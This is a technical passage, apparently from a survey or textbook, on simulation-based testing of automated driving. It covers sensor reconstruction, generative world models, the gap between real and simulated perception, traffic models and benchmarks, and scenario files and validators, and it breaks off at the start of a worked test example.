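For each section of the ray, *c* is the colour, α is the opacity, and *T* is the share of light that passes through all the sections in front. If three sections have opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 from front to back, their colours contribute 10%, 72% and 16% of the pixel. During training, the program compares the calculated pixels with the recorded ones and adjusts the function until they match.

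*Gaussian splatting* represents the scene as many soft, semi-transparent blobs instead. The program projects them onto the image and blends them in order of distance, which is much faster than following every ray. The standard method assumes a camera without lens distortion or a rolling shutter, and it does not directly support lidar. Several later extensions add support for these.

Chen, Haines and colleagues (2025), in *SaLF*, combined the advantages of both. Their method, developed at the self-driving company Waabi and two Canadian universities, divides the scene into small cubes that a program can either project quickly or examine ray by ray. They compared it with three earlier methods on ten recorded street scenes, using the same type of graphics card:

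| Method | Camera images per second | Lidar scans per second | Hours to rebuild a scene | Median lidar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSim (NeRF) | 1.3 | 11.8 | 1.67 | 10.0 cm |
| NeuRAD (NeRF) | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.48 | 8.5 cm |
| Street Gaussians (splatting) | 115.5 | Not supported | 2.26 | Not supported |
| SaLF, smaller version | 54.5 | 640 | 0.31 | 14.2 cm |

A larger version of SaLF reduced the lidar error to 11.1 centimetres and still produced 430 scans per second. It also learned from the recordings to predict which laser pulses would not return, and was right for 92.7% of pulses, compared with 96.2% for NeuRAD and 91.0% for UniSim. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many pulses actually returned. If 90% did, a program that always predicted a return would be right 90% of the time.

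Reconstruction programs usually store moving vehicles separately from the background, so that testers can move or remove them. Pedestrians are harder to represent because their bodies change shape as they walk. Chen and colleagues state that their method would need further changes to handle this.

### Leaving the recorded path

A reconstruction contains only what the sensors recorded. If the original car drove past a parked van, its cameras may never have recorded the pavement behind it. When the simulated car swerves 2 metres to the left, its cameras should show part of that pavement, but the program has no data for it. Even for surfaces that the cameras did record, images taken along a single path can fit several three-dimensional shapes that look the same from that path but different from the side. As a result, the simulated images contain blur, missing surfaces and objects that float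 in the air.

Common measures of image quality can miss this problem. Chen and colleagues, following earlier studies, trained each method on every second image of a drive and tested it on the images in between, so every test image was taken on the recorded path, close to two training images. In a separate test, they moved the camera 2 metres. NeuRAD performed best, mainly because a second neural network cleans up its images. Without that network, it performed about as well as SaLF.

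*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) studies the effect in closed loop by comparing NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator, NuRec, with OmniDreams, a newer system that generates images. The researchers saved the paths that driving models had taken in both simulators, replayed each path in both, and grouped the videos by their average distance from the recorded path. They scored the videos by *Fréchet video distance* (FVD), which measures how much the statistics of a set of videos differ from those of real ones. The two simulators scored about equally well near the recorded path. Farther away, NuRec became much less realistic, while OmniDreams stayed fairly stable.

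NVIDIA has an interest in promoting its new system, but it also makes the old one. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) likewise describes reconstruction as most reliable near the recorded path. This is a problem for testing, because faulty software is especially likely to leave that path. NVIDIA's test protocol counts a collision or a departure from the road only while the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path. This prevents poor images from causing false alarms, but it also means that a car that swerves across two lanes and then crashes does not count as a failure.

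Another option is to combine a reconstruction with a conventional simulator. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a program that rebuilds the road and parked cars of a recorded drive in CARLA and uses Gaussian splatting to make the images more realistic. A camera-based driving model completed every run with these images and consistently failed with CARLA's own. The study covered only one scenario, but it suggests that some failures in simulators come from the images rather than the traffic.

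### Generated sensor data

A *generative world model* does not need a complete reconstruction of the scene. It learns from many hours of recorded driving how streets look and change, then produces new images step by step. OmniDreams, which NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving, receives four inputs:

- a first camera image, which sets the appearance of the scene,
- a text description of the weather, light and surroundings,
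- a simple drawing of the lane lines, signs and boxes around road users, as each camera would see them,
- its own recent images.

The harness still calculates where every vehicle is. It updates the drawing after each driving decision, and OmniDreams turns the drawing into realistic video. A tester can run the same situation at night or in snow by changing the text.

Waymo (2026) describes a similar system that it developed from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. It produces both camera and lidar data, and Waymo has used it to simulate a tornado, a flooded street and an encounter with an elephant. Most other systems produce only images, as *World Models* (2026) points out, although production vehicles routinely combine cameras, lidar and radar. Xiaomi, for example, feeds generated video for seven cameras to its own driving software, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026).

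Public evidence for the companies' systems is uneven. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British company Wayve, describes how the company's GAIA-2 model generates video for several cameras. Wayve said of the model's successor, GAIA-3, that early studies closely matched real driving and that five times fewer synthetic tests had to be rejected, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Outsiders cannot judge either claim without the number of tests or the rule for rejecting them.

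Generated data also causes some problems that other simulators do not have, one of which is that errors build up. *HelloWorld* (2026), which connects a world model to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 driving model, explains that the driving model chooses its path from generated images, while the world model builds on its own earlier output. In OmniDreams, the FVD (lower is better) rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds, and a less carefully trained version reached 409.2. NVIDIA's researchers still describe the quality as decent after several minutes.

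OmniDreams also delays the driving model's reactions. The four-camera version generates images in batches of 16 per camera, each covering 533 milliseconds of driving, and the harness has to fix the paths of all vehicles for that period in advance. If a pedestrian appears in the first image of a batch, the driving model cannot change course until the next batch, by which time a car moving at 15 metres per second has travelled 8 metres. The single-camera version halves this delay. Shorter batches would solve the problem, and NVIDIA aims eventually to generate one image at a time.

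The images can also differ from the ground truth. A conventional simulator calculates each image from the positions of the objects, whereas a world model only uses those positions as guidance, so it might draw a cyclist half a metre from the correct place or leave one out. NVIDIA trained a variant that can animate objects for which the harness has no box, such as an unusual animal that a tester has added to the first image. The variant is useful for testing whether the software reacts to strange objects, but a validator that checks distances cannot detect a collision with an object that has no recorded position.

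World models also need a lot of computing power. OmniDreams can produce 68 images per second for one camera on a single GB300, a data-centre graphics processor, but its four-camera version used 16 GB300s to reach 105 images per second. A compromise that needs less computing power is to use the world model only to repair reconstructed images. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams to remove blur and floating objects while keeping the layout of the scene. This version still has to invent whatever the original cameras did not record.

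### Comparing perception on real and simulated data

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes *fidelity*, how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of a real system, from *realism*, a broader resemblance to reality. A generated snowstorm can look realistic without matching any real street. To measure fidelity, researchers need a real recording and a simulation of the same scene, with the sensors in the same positions. They then run the same perception software on both and compare what it detects.

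A comparison of real and simulated images should cover individual detections, not just totals. For example, a detector might find 80 of the 100 pedestrians in a recording in the real images and 80 in the simulated ones. If only 64 are the same people, the detector gives a different answer for 32 of the 100. Simulated images should also lead the detector to make the same mistakes it makes on real ones. If they are too clean, the detector will find pedestrians that it would miss on the road.

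Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on 187 recorded highway sequences. They fed real and simulated data to the same driving software and treated its detections on the real data as the correct answers. The detections on simulated data had an average precision of 0.78 for SaLF and 0.74 for UniSim, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The end points of the software's five-second plans from real and simulated data differed by an average of 0.83 for SaLF and 0.99 for UniSim, presumably in metres. Even with SaLF, the planned position therefore shifted by about half a car's width on average. Because the test was open-loop, it does not show whether such differences would grow or cancel out over a whole drive.

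Better-looking images do not necessarily produce better agreement with real data. On the street scenes, UniSim scored better than SaLF on LPIPS, a measure designed to reflect how similar two images look to people, and had a smaller lidar error. Yet on the highway sequences, SaLF agreed better with the real data at every stage. The two tests used different recordings, so this is not a clean comparison, but NVIDIA's results show a similar pattern. An intermediate version of OmniDreams had an FVD of 31.7, and a standard vehicle detector scored 0.22 on its videos. The final version with a faster image decoder had a worse FVD of 45.4 but a much better detection score of 0.38.

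Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about image scores. They ran several object detectors and a mapping model on real and NeRF-rendered data, and found that LPIPS and FID, a relative of FVD for single images, were strong indicators of the gap in perception between the two. However, they studied only one rendering technique. Image scores may well be useful for tuning a single simulator but unreliable for choosing between different kinds.

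A faint pattern in the pixels or slightly wrong sensor noise can also change a neural network's output, even though a person would easily overlook it. The effect depends on the task as well, so a result for one perception model may not hold for another. *NeuralSRender* (2026) tested this in the opposite direction, by training perception models on simulated images and testing them on real ones. Making CARLA's images more realistic with a video model raised an object detector's score from 35.1 to 40.6 out of 100. A simpler version, which gave the video model only the distances in the scene, lowered the detector's score from 35.1 to 30.9. But it raised the score of a second model, which labels every pixel as road, car and so on, from 32.4 to 37.4.

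A detection score on simulated data is hard to interpret without the same detector's score on real data. NVIDIA ran its vehicle detector on 1,000 generated clips, and the best version of OmniDreams scored 0.40. The researchers do not report a score for the real videos, so the detector may account for some of the shortfall. They also compared four driving models on 501 scenes and found the same ranking in OmniDreams as in NuRec. The agreement is encouraging, but three of the four were the same model with four, two or one cameras, and the reference was another simulator rather than real driving.

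Some of the gap comes from differences between sensors rather than from simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares a detector's results on nuScenes, a public collection of real drives, with its results on simulated data whose sensors were set up to match. The detector did worse on the simulated data, mainly because the sensor data itself differed. But similar losses occur between two real cars with different sensors, so comparisons should use recordings from the car the harness is meant to imitate.

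Simulating less of the real world can considerably reduce the gap between simulated and real sensor data. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares software simulation with a mixed-reality set-up that combines a real vehicle with simulated elements. The mixed-reality set-up raised similarity to the real camera images from 0.21 to 0.93, where 1 means identical, and cut the lidar error by more than 60%. The typical working distances were only 40 to 120 centimetres, so the figures may not apply to full-size cars.

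Developers can also adapt the perception software to the simulator. Lindström and colleagues trained models to tolerate the flaws in NeRF images, which made the models more robust to simulated data and in some cases improved their results on real data. But retraining changes the software under test, so the simulated results apply to the car only if it runs the same retrained version on the road.

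Small perception errors can have larger effects in closed-loop simulation. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) compares how far simulated drives drifted sideways with and without perception running on the reconstructed sensor data. With perception, the 90th-percentile drift rose from 8 to 43 centimetres when the car followed another vehicle, and from 4 to 99 centimetres when another vehicle cut in. A drift of 99 centimetres is enough to put a car over the lane line.

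## Simulating the other road users

Realistic sensor data helps only if the simulated cars and people also behave realistically. Software that merges recklessly will pass its tests if the other drivers always brake to make room, and even careful software will fail if they never brake.

### Caroline's exchangeable drivers

In Caroline's simulator, every moving object had a *motion behaviour*, a routine that calculated its next position and orientation. Rauskolb and colleagues describe three. One let a developer drive a car by keyboard, another made a car follow a route file, and the third moved the ego vehicle along the path the driving software chose. All behaviours had the same interface, so developers could swap them even during a run, for example to imitate a change in the weather. They could also combine behaviours, such as those of a truck and its trailer.

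A recording or a neural network could fit behind the same interface. These are the usual choices:

| Method | Reacts to the ego vehicle? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path and timing | No | Creates exactly the intended situation | Misses the ego vehicle if it arrives early or late |
| Route follower | Only with extra rules | Covers long drives with little scripting | May drive into whatever is in its way |
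| Rule-based driver | Yes | Few settings, each with a clear meaning | Too considerate and too uniform |
| Replayed recording | No | Real human behaviour | Wrong once the ego vehicle departs from the recording |
| Learned model | Yes | Can imitate human lane changes and yielding | Hard to control, and weak on rare behaviour |
| Copies of the driving software | Yes | Shows how automated cars deal with each other | All copies share the same faults |
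| Person at a driving simulator | Yes | Real human reactions | Slow and never quite repeatable |

Starting a scripted manoeuvre at a fixed time can invalidate a test without anyone noticing. Suppose a scripted car cuts in 10 seconds into the test, 8 metres ahead of where the ego vehicle should be. If a new version of the software drives more cautiously and is one second behind at 15 metres per second, the gap is 23 metres, and the test passes without the software having faced a close cut-in. To avoid this, the harness can start the manoeuvre when the ego vehicle comes within a set distance of the scripted car.

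Running several driving systems in one simulated world is worthwhile because automated cars also meet each other. In the Urban Challenge final, Caroline failed to give way to Talos, the driverless car from MIT. The two later collided in an open area without lanes, after Caroline had tried to pass by pulling to the right. Rauskolb and colleagues never established which car was to blame. Two copies of Caroline would both have pulled to the right, so a test with copies alone could easily have missed the problem. The platform of Cui and colleagues can avoid this weakness because it accepts control units from several manufacturers.

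### The intelligent driver model

The best-known rule-based driver is the *intelligent driver model* (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and from the car ahead:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^δ − (*s*\* / *s*)²]

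*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | The car's speed | |
| Δ*v* | Its speed minus that of the car ahead | |
| *s* | Gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | |
| *s*\* | Gap the driver wants at this moment | |
| *v*₀ | Speed the driver wants on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| *T* | Time gap the driver keeps | 1.6 s |
| *a* | Maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
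| *b* | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| δ | How suddenly acceleration fades near *v*₀ | 4 |
| *s*₀ | Gap in standing traffic | 2 m |

On an empty road, the last term in the brackets is zero and the car accelerates until it reaches its desired speed. When the gap is smaller than the driver wants, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind another that is doing 15. The desired speed of 120 km/h is 33.3 metres per second, so (*v* / *v*₀)⁴ = 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. The desired gap is

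*s*\* = 2 + 20 × 1.6 + 20 × 5 / (2 × √(0.73 × 1.67)) ≈ 2 + 32 + 45.3 = 79.3 metres,

and the acceleration is

0.73 × [1 − 0.13 − (79.3 / 40)²] ≈ −2.2 metres per second squared.

The car therefore brakes moderately. If both cars were doing 20 metres per second, the desired gap would be only 34 metres, and the car would accelerate slightly, at 0.1 metres per second squared.

The model needs almost no computing time, and a tester can make a driver more aggressive by reducing *T*. But it only handles a single lane, so lane changes need separate rules, and it cannot make a driver steer around an obstacle or wave somebody through. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a junction where the IDM car always took the right of way, as if the ego vehicle were not there, whereas a learned model yielded.

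### Why replay reports false collisions

Replaying recorded traffic avoids inventing any behaviour. The harness moves every other road user exactly as recorded, and the software under test drives the ego vehicle in place of the original driver. This works as long as the software drives much as that driver did.

Suppose the original driver was doing 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed, and neither braked for the next five seconds. In the simulation, the software under test detects a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and immediately starts braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. After *t* seconds, the gap has shrunk by ½ × 2 × *t*² metres, so it reaches zero after √20 ≈ 4.5 seconds. The recorded car behind is still doing 15 metres per second and the ego vehicle only 6, so the test registers a rear-end collision at a relative speed of 32 km/h. A human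 driver in the car behind who reacted after one second and braked at the same rate would have stopped 5 metres short of the ego vehicle.

The test has penalised the software for being careful. A team that tuned its software to pass would teach it to brake later.

One remedy is to keep the replay but excuse such collisions. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) does not count a collision against the ego vehicle if it was standing still, or if the other road user hit it from behind while it was moving forwards. A sideways contact with a car counts only if the ego vehicle was straddling lanes or had a corner outside the drivable area. A sideways contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts whenever the ego vehicle was moving. These rules remove the false alarm in the example, but they would also excuse software that causes a rear-end collision by braking hard for no reason. The harness therefore needs a separate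 check for unnecessary braking.

### Reactive traffic and its own uncertainty

The other remedy is to let the traffic react to the ego vehicle. In the example, an IDM driver behind the ego vehicle would brake as the gap shrank. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, reports that replacing recorded cars with IDM drivers reduces false collisions and lets scenarios run longer.

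*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021), from the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft, measured the effect using a traffic model trained on 1,000 hours of recordings. The researchers tested a planner that had also learned from human driving. The number of rear-end collisions and the number of times the planner was too passive both differed significantly between replayed and learned traffic, and some of the rear-end collisions in replay were false alarms. The learned traffic also exposed a real fault that is hard to notice in replay. The planner had learned to associate the movement of other cars with what it should do itself. In replay, the surrounding cars pull away as they did in the recording, and such a planner may simply do the same. If the car behind is waiting for the ego vehicle, neither moves.

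Making simulated traffic reactive can increase the number of collisions. *REINS* (2026) tested two planners in replayed motorway traffic, then repeated the tests with cars within 50 metres of the ego vehicle switching to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) once they began to interact with it. The share of tests with a collision rose from 6.1% to 6.9% for one planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the other. This may be because a replayed car moves out of the way as it did in the recording, even if its driver would not have done so in response to the ego vehicle's new behaviour.

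Reactive traffic adds uncertainty because the result depends on assumptions about how other people drive. If the ego vehicle pulls out at 10 metres per second, 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the formula with the typical values above makes the other car brake at 113 metres per second squared, more than ten times what tyres can manage. The model avoids collisions partly because the formula does not limit braking.

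With a more realistic braking limit of 8 metres per second squared, the other car still avoids the ego vehicle by almost 4 metres, because it starts braking immediately. If its driver needs one second to react, the car reaches the ego vehicle just as the driver begins to brake, and hits it at a relative speed of 36 km/h. The tester's choice of reaction time therefore determines whether this merge passes or fails.

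Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, explain that replay makes other drivers seem far too aggressive, because they never depart from their path, whereas IDM drivers are too accommodating. It makes sense to run important scenarios with both. If the software passes only with IDM traffic, somebody should check whether it was relying on the other drivers to accommodate it.

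The choice of traffic also affects benchmark scores. In *nuPlan-R*, a simple planner scored 62.3 in IDM traffic and 57.5 in learned traffic on one set of scenarios. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners in several kinds of traffic, including aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. One rule-based planner scored from 12.1 to 20.5 on interactive scenarios, depending on the traffic. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation scored 85 to 90 in replayed traffic, the kind used in their training, but had difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. A closed-loop score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the traffic model.

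### How developers train a traffic model

Many current traffic models predict the next piece of each road user's movement, the way a language model predicts the next piece of a text. SMART, a widely used design, cuts movements into half-second pieces called *tokens*. One token might stand for driving straight on for 5 metres, and another for turning slightly left while slowing down. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses a version of SMART with 1,024 movement tokens.

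*TrajTok* explains that a vocabulary of movement tokens taken from recordings leaves out unusual movements, while one built by rule includes many that no road user needs. Its method generates candidate tokens by rule and uses recordings to select from them.

Training can have up to three stages:

1. The model receives the map and the last second or so of a recorded scene, and predicts each road user's next token. Training raises the probability of what actually happened.
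2. The model drives the road users itself and learns from the situations that result. This stage is necessary because in a simulation the model continues from its own output, and small errors soon lead to situations that are not in the recordings.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good simulated drives.

*Diffusion models* are an alternative. They start from random movements and refine them step by step into plausible ones.

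### Scoring realism

The main public comparison of traffic models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving company started in 2023. A model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, and has to continue the scene for 8 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. It does this 32 times, for up to 128 cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The ego vehicle needs a separate model, so that the traffic model could in principle be used with other driving software.

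A scene can continue in many realistic ways, but the recording contains only one, so the challenge measures how probable the recorded behaviour is according to the 32 simulated futures. For the speed of one car, the 32 futures of 80 steps each give 2,560 simulated values, which the scoring program sorts into a histogram. If 40% of these values are about 10 metres per second and 10% are about zero, a real car that spent half the time at 10 metres per second and half standing still gets a speed score of √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, the geometric mean of the two probabilities.

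A model that copied the recording 32 times would have 50% of its speeds in each range, but it would score 0.5 rather than 1 because the program ignores when each speed occurred. For the same reason, copies of the recordings averaged 0.722 with the original scoring, and Montali and colleagues treat that average as a practical upper limit.

According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version of the challenge scores ten features in this way. The features describe the road users' motion, distances and collisions, and whether they stay on the road and obey traffic lights. The overall score is a weighted average.

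The best entry in the 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scored 0.645. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 challenge with 0.7852. SMART-R1, the model in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), uses all three stages of training and scored 0.7858 a few months later. Waymo changed the scoring between those years, so the rise from 2023 does not measure progress. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The best score on Wizwand's *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* page, which collects published results, is 0.7865.

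Rule-based traffic does worse. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 under the 2024 scoring for SUMO, an open-source, rule-based traffic simulator. It argues that SUMO nevertheless takes less computation to run and is easier to understand, which helps a programmer find out why a simulated car braked.

### What a high score leaves open

In the challenge, each entrant's models control every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, but in a real test the ego vehicle does things that the traffic model did not predict. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording, for example by turning the other way or stopping early. The scenarios were chosen to put pressure on the other drivers while still letting them resolve the situation by reacting reasonably. Simply replaying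 the other vehicles' recorded movements led to a collision with the ego vehicle in 83% of the scenarios.

The table gives the average number of other road users per scenario that collided with the ego vehicle and were at fault:

| Traffic model | Model controls every vehicle | Ego vehicle drives independently |
|---|---|---|
| CTG (diffusion) | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
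| CATK (SMART with closed-loop training) | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

Even the best models caused about one collision in every seven scenarios, roughly ten to fifteen times as many as when they controlled every road user. CATK scored higher than SMART on the kind of realism measure the challenge uses, but reacted no better. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be much lower. But faulty driving software also creates difficult situations, so when a learned driver hits the ego vehicle, testers should treat the collision with some of the suspicion they would give one caused by a replayed driver.

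The score is also a poor measure of how well a model reproduces rare and reckless behaviour. If one recorded scene in 1,000 contains a reckless driver, a model that can never produce such a driver loses at most 0.001 of its average score. The training data may well lack such behaviour too. Waymo's dataset comes from 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each, about 570 hours in all, so it may contain no examples of behaviour that a car encounters once in several thousand hours.

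Some entrants made the problem worse by selecting futures with few collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted drivers and near misses are part of real traffic. They also warn that discarding simulated collisions afterwards can remove collisions the ego vehicle caused, which makes the driving software look safer than it is.

Cornelisse shows in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that the score can even penalize good driving. Collisions and road departures account for half of the score. In a random sample of 5,000 scenes, the recorded data showed 4.2% of road users colliding and 16.3% leaving the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to errors in the data. A hypothetical driver who behaved exactly as recorded but never collided or left the road would score only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The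 tiny differences between the leading models may therefore partly reflect how well they reproduce errors in the data.

The challenge also leaves out road users who appear after the first moment, so a model can win without simulating a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrians and cyclists are harder to simulate than cars. They can stop or turn within a step or two and often don't keep to lanes, so a model like IDM does not fit them. They are also scarce in the data. In Bergamini and colleagues' recordings, pedestrians made up 5.9% of the labelled road users and cyclists 1.6%. A traffic model can therefore score well on average while simulating both badly, so developers should ask for separate results for each group.

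nuPlan makes cars reactive but continues to replay pedestrians and cyclists, because its developers found their behaviour often uncooperative and hard to model. The replay fault therefore remains for the people most at risk. Suppose a recorded pedestrian crossed just behind the original car. If the software under test drives more slowly, the pedestrian walks into the side of the ego vehicle. Under the rules of *ReactBench-AD*, this counts against the software if the vehicle is moving. A person on a real pavement would probably have waited.

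A simple reactive pedestrian can follow a rule for accepting gaps in traffic. Crossing a lane 3.5 metres wide at 1.4 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds. A hurried pedestrian might step out if the next car is 3 seconds away, while a cautious one might wait for a gap of 6 seconds. Developers can vary the behaviour by drawing this threshold and the walking speed at random, and record the random seed so that they can repeat a test. Some pedestrians should also ignore the rule, as people do when they are looking at their phones, because a test in which every pedestrian waits for a safe gap can't show that the car fails to brake for one who doesn't.

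### Road users made hostile on purpose

Ordinary traffic rarely causes problems for the car under test, so testers sometimes make the traffic hostile. On Cui and colleagues' platform, the car continuously sends its position, speed and acceleration to a program that controls some of the vehicles around it. The program uses reinforcement learning or game theory to choose their manoeuvres, such as aggressive overtaking, straddling lanes, repeated lane changes or sudden braking. If the car handles these well, the program makes the other drivers more aggressive.

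Making the simulated drivers more aggressive as the software improves finds weaknesses quickly, but it makes versions of the software hard to compare, because the better version faces a harder test. For comparisons, the level of aggression should stay the same.

A sufficiently hostile driver can make any car crash. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second when another car moves in 5 metres ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle reacts after half a second and brakes just as hard. It needs a gap of 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres to avoid a collision but has only 5, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of 4 metres per second (14 km/h). No driver with that reaction time could have avoided the collision by braking. If the gap had been 15 metres, a collision would have been good evidence of a fault, because prompt braking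 would have prevented it.

A failure provoked by an implausible road user is also weak evidence because, if real drivers never behave that way, it tells us nothing about the car's safety on the road. Fixing it can even do harm, because software that prepares for every neighbouring car to swerve and brake at full force would leave enormous gaps and might never merge. Strange movements can also cause prediction errors that real traffic would not. Even some learned models that are not meant to be hostile produce impossible movements. In *ReactSim-Bench*, SMART's cars broke the acceleration limits 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the recorded cars.

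Testers should check that a hostile road user's behaviour is plausible before they blame the software. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on the unusual ego behaviour in *ReactSim-Bench*. They used rules to remove movements that were physically impossible or left the drivable area, then checked by hand that the other drivers could have avoided a collision in the remaining cases. For hostile traffic, it also helps to compare the manoeuvre with recordings of real drivers. A manoeuvre that doesn't appear in a few hundred hours of recordings can still be plausible, because drivers do run red lights and fall asleep at the wheel. Crash reports are a better guide to such cases than ordinary traffic data.

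## Writing test drives that judge themselves

Nobody can watch thousands of simulated drives a night, so each drive needs a rule for deciding whether it went well. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a simulated test as the software under test, its environment, a task, and an *oracle*, which checks whether the software behaved as expected. A scenario file describes the environment and the task, and validators serve as the oracle.

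### What a scenario file contains

Caroline's team described roads in DARPA's text format, which lists lanes, junctions and parking spots and how they connect. Rauskolb and colleagues report that the team needed so many of these files that it built a graphical editor for them. Separate files described obstacles as polygons. Berger and Rumpe list the lack of a formal scenario description as a drawback of Caroline's framework because it made new tests laborious to set up.

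Hesperia therefore has its own scenario language, with more than 25 kinds of element for stationary surroundings, such as lane markings and traffic rules, and nearly 20 for moving vehicles and their behaviour. Developers could write a scenario as text or drag its elements onto a map. The simulated sensors and the validators used the same description, so each lane was in the same place for both.

Today's common formats also separate the road from the traffic. They come from ASAM, which publishes standards for vehicle development. OpenDRIVE files describe the geometry of roads and lanes, road markings and signals, while OpenSCENARIO XML files describe what moves. On 19 May, ASAM (2026) released OpenDRIVE 1.9.0, the current version, and OpenSCENARIO XML 1.4.0.

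ASAM's *Introduction* to OpenSCENARIO explains that a scenario consists of a storyboard whose events each have a trigger and an action. In a cut-in test, the trigger might be that the ego vehicle is less than 20 metres behind a car in the next lane, and the action might be that this car changes lanes. Numbers such as this distance can be parameters, so a program can vary them without rewriting the scenario.

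The standard leaves out test verdicts, detailed vehicle dynamics and nearly all driver behaviour models. A file can set the weather, but the standard does not specify how a simulator should apply it. Heavy rain might make the road slippery in one simulator and only darken the images in another. Teams therefore have to store the pass criteria separately and record which simulator they used.

A sister standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL, works more like a programming language. A tester can leave details open. For example, the tester can specify that a car cuts in between 10 and 30 metres ahead, and a tool then chooses the exact distance. ASAM released version 2.2.0 in March 2026 and intends it for proving grounds as well as simulators.

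### Validators and the final verdict

Basarke and colleagues describe how Caroline's harness ran its validators at every step, then called `hasPassed()` at the end of the drive to collect the results. Hesperia's validators join the modules' shared session but can only read its messages.

In the summer of 2009, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and RWTH Aachen University used Hesperia to develop a car that navigates with a digital map. It had three validators:

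| Validator | When it returns true |
|---|---|
| `DestinationReachedReporter` | The car has reached its final destination |
| `ShortestRouteChosenReporter` | The car has passed all the waypoints of the shortest route, which the validator calculates from the map |
| `DistanceToRouteReporter` | The car was never further from a given route than a set threshold |

The developers combined these validators into test cases with CxxTest, a standard tool for testing C++ programs. The combination matters because `DistanceToRouteReporter` would pass a car that never left its parking space, since the car would also never leave its route. The other two validators would fail it. None of the three checks for collisions, so a car that hit parked vehicles while following the correct route would pass them all. They were adequate for testing navigation, but a test of driving in traffic needs more checks.

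### Writing a rule as a formula

Most driving requirements state that something must always be true, or must become true within a certain time. *Signal temporal logic* is a notation for such requirements that also gives each one a *margin*. The margin is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it didn't, and its size shows by how much.

Let *d*(*t*) be the gap between the ego vehicle and the nearest obstacle at time *t*. A rule that the gap must never fall below 1 metre is

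always (*d*(*t*) ≥ 1), with margin = the smallest value of *d*(*t*) − 1 during the drive.

If the smallest gap was 1.24 metres, the margin is 0.24 metres. Now let *r*(*t*) be the distance to the destination. A rule that the car must come within 2 metres of it in 40 seconds is

eventually within 40 s (*r*(*t*) ≤ 2), with margin = the largest value of 2 − *r*(*t*) in those 40 seconds.

An "always" rule takes its margin from the worst moment of the drive, and an "eventually" rule from the best. If a drive has to satisfy several rules, its overall margin is the smallest of theirs. This requires a common scale, because 0.24 metres and 0.3 metres per second are not comparable. Dividing each margin by its rule's threshold is a simple solution, though it still involves a judgement about how serious each violation is.

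Rules can also depend on a condition. "Whenever a pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead, the car must slow to 5 metres per second within 2 seconds" becomes

always (pedestrian at least 20 m away, or eventually within 2 s speed ≤ 5 m/s).

This rule holds if no pedestrian comes within 20 metres, so a mistake in the scenario can produce a pass without testing anything. The test therefore needs another validator to confirm that the pedestrian came that close.

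### A complete test: passing a parked car

Rauskolb and colleagues use the task of passing a stationary obstacle to explain how their team built a test. The version below uses invented numbers.

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Road file | Straight road with one 3.5-metre lane in each direction and a limit of 30 km/h |
| Obstacle | Car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, parked at the right edge of the lane, 100 metres ahead |
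| Noise | Slowly changing sideways error in the parked car's reported position, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and a fixed random seed |
| Start | Ego vehicle, also 1.8 metres wide, standing in the middle of its lane |
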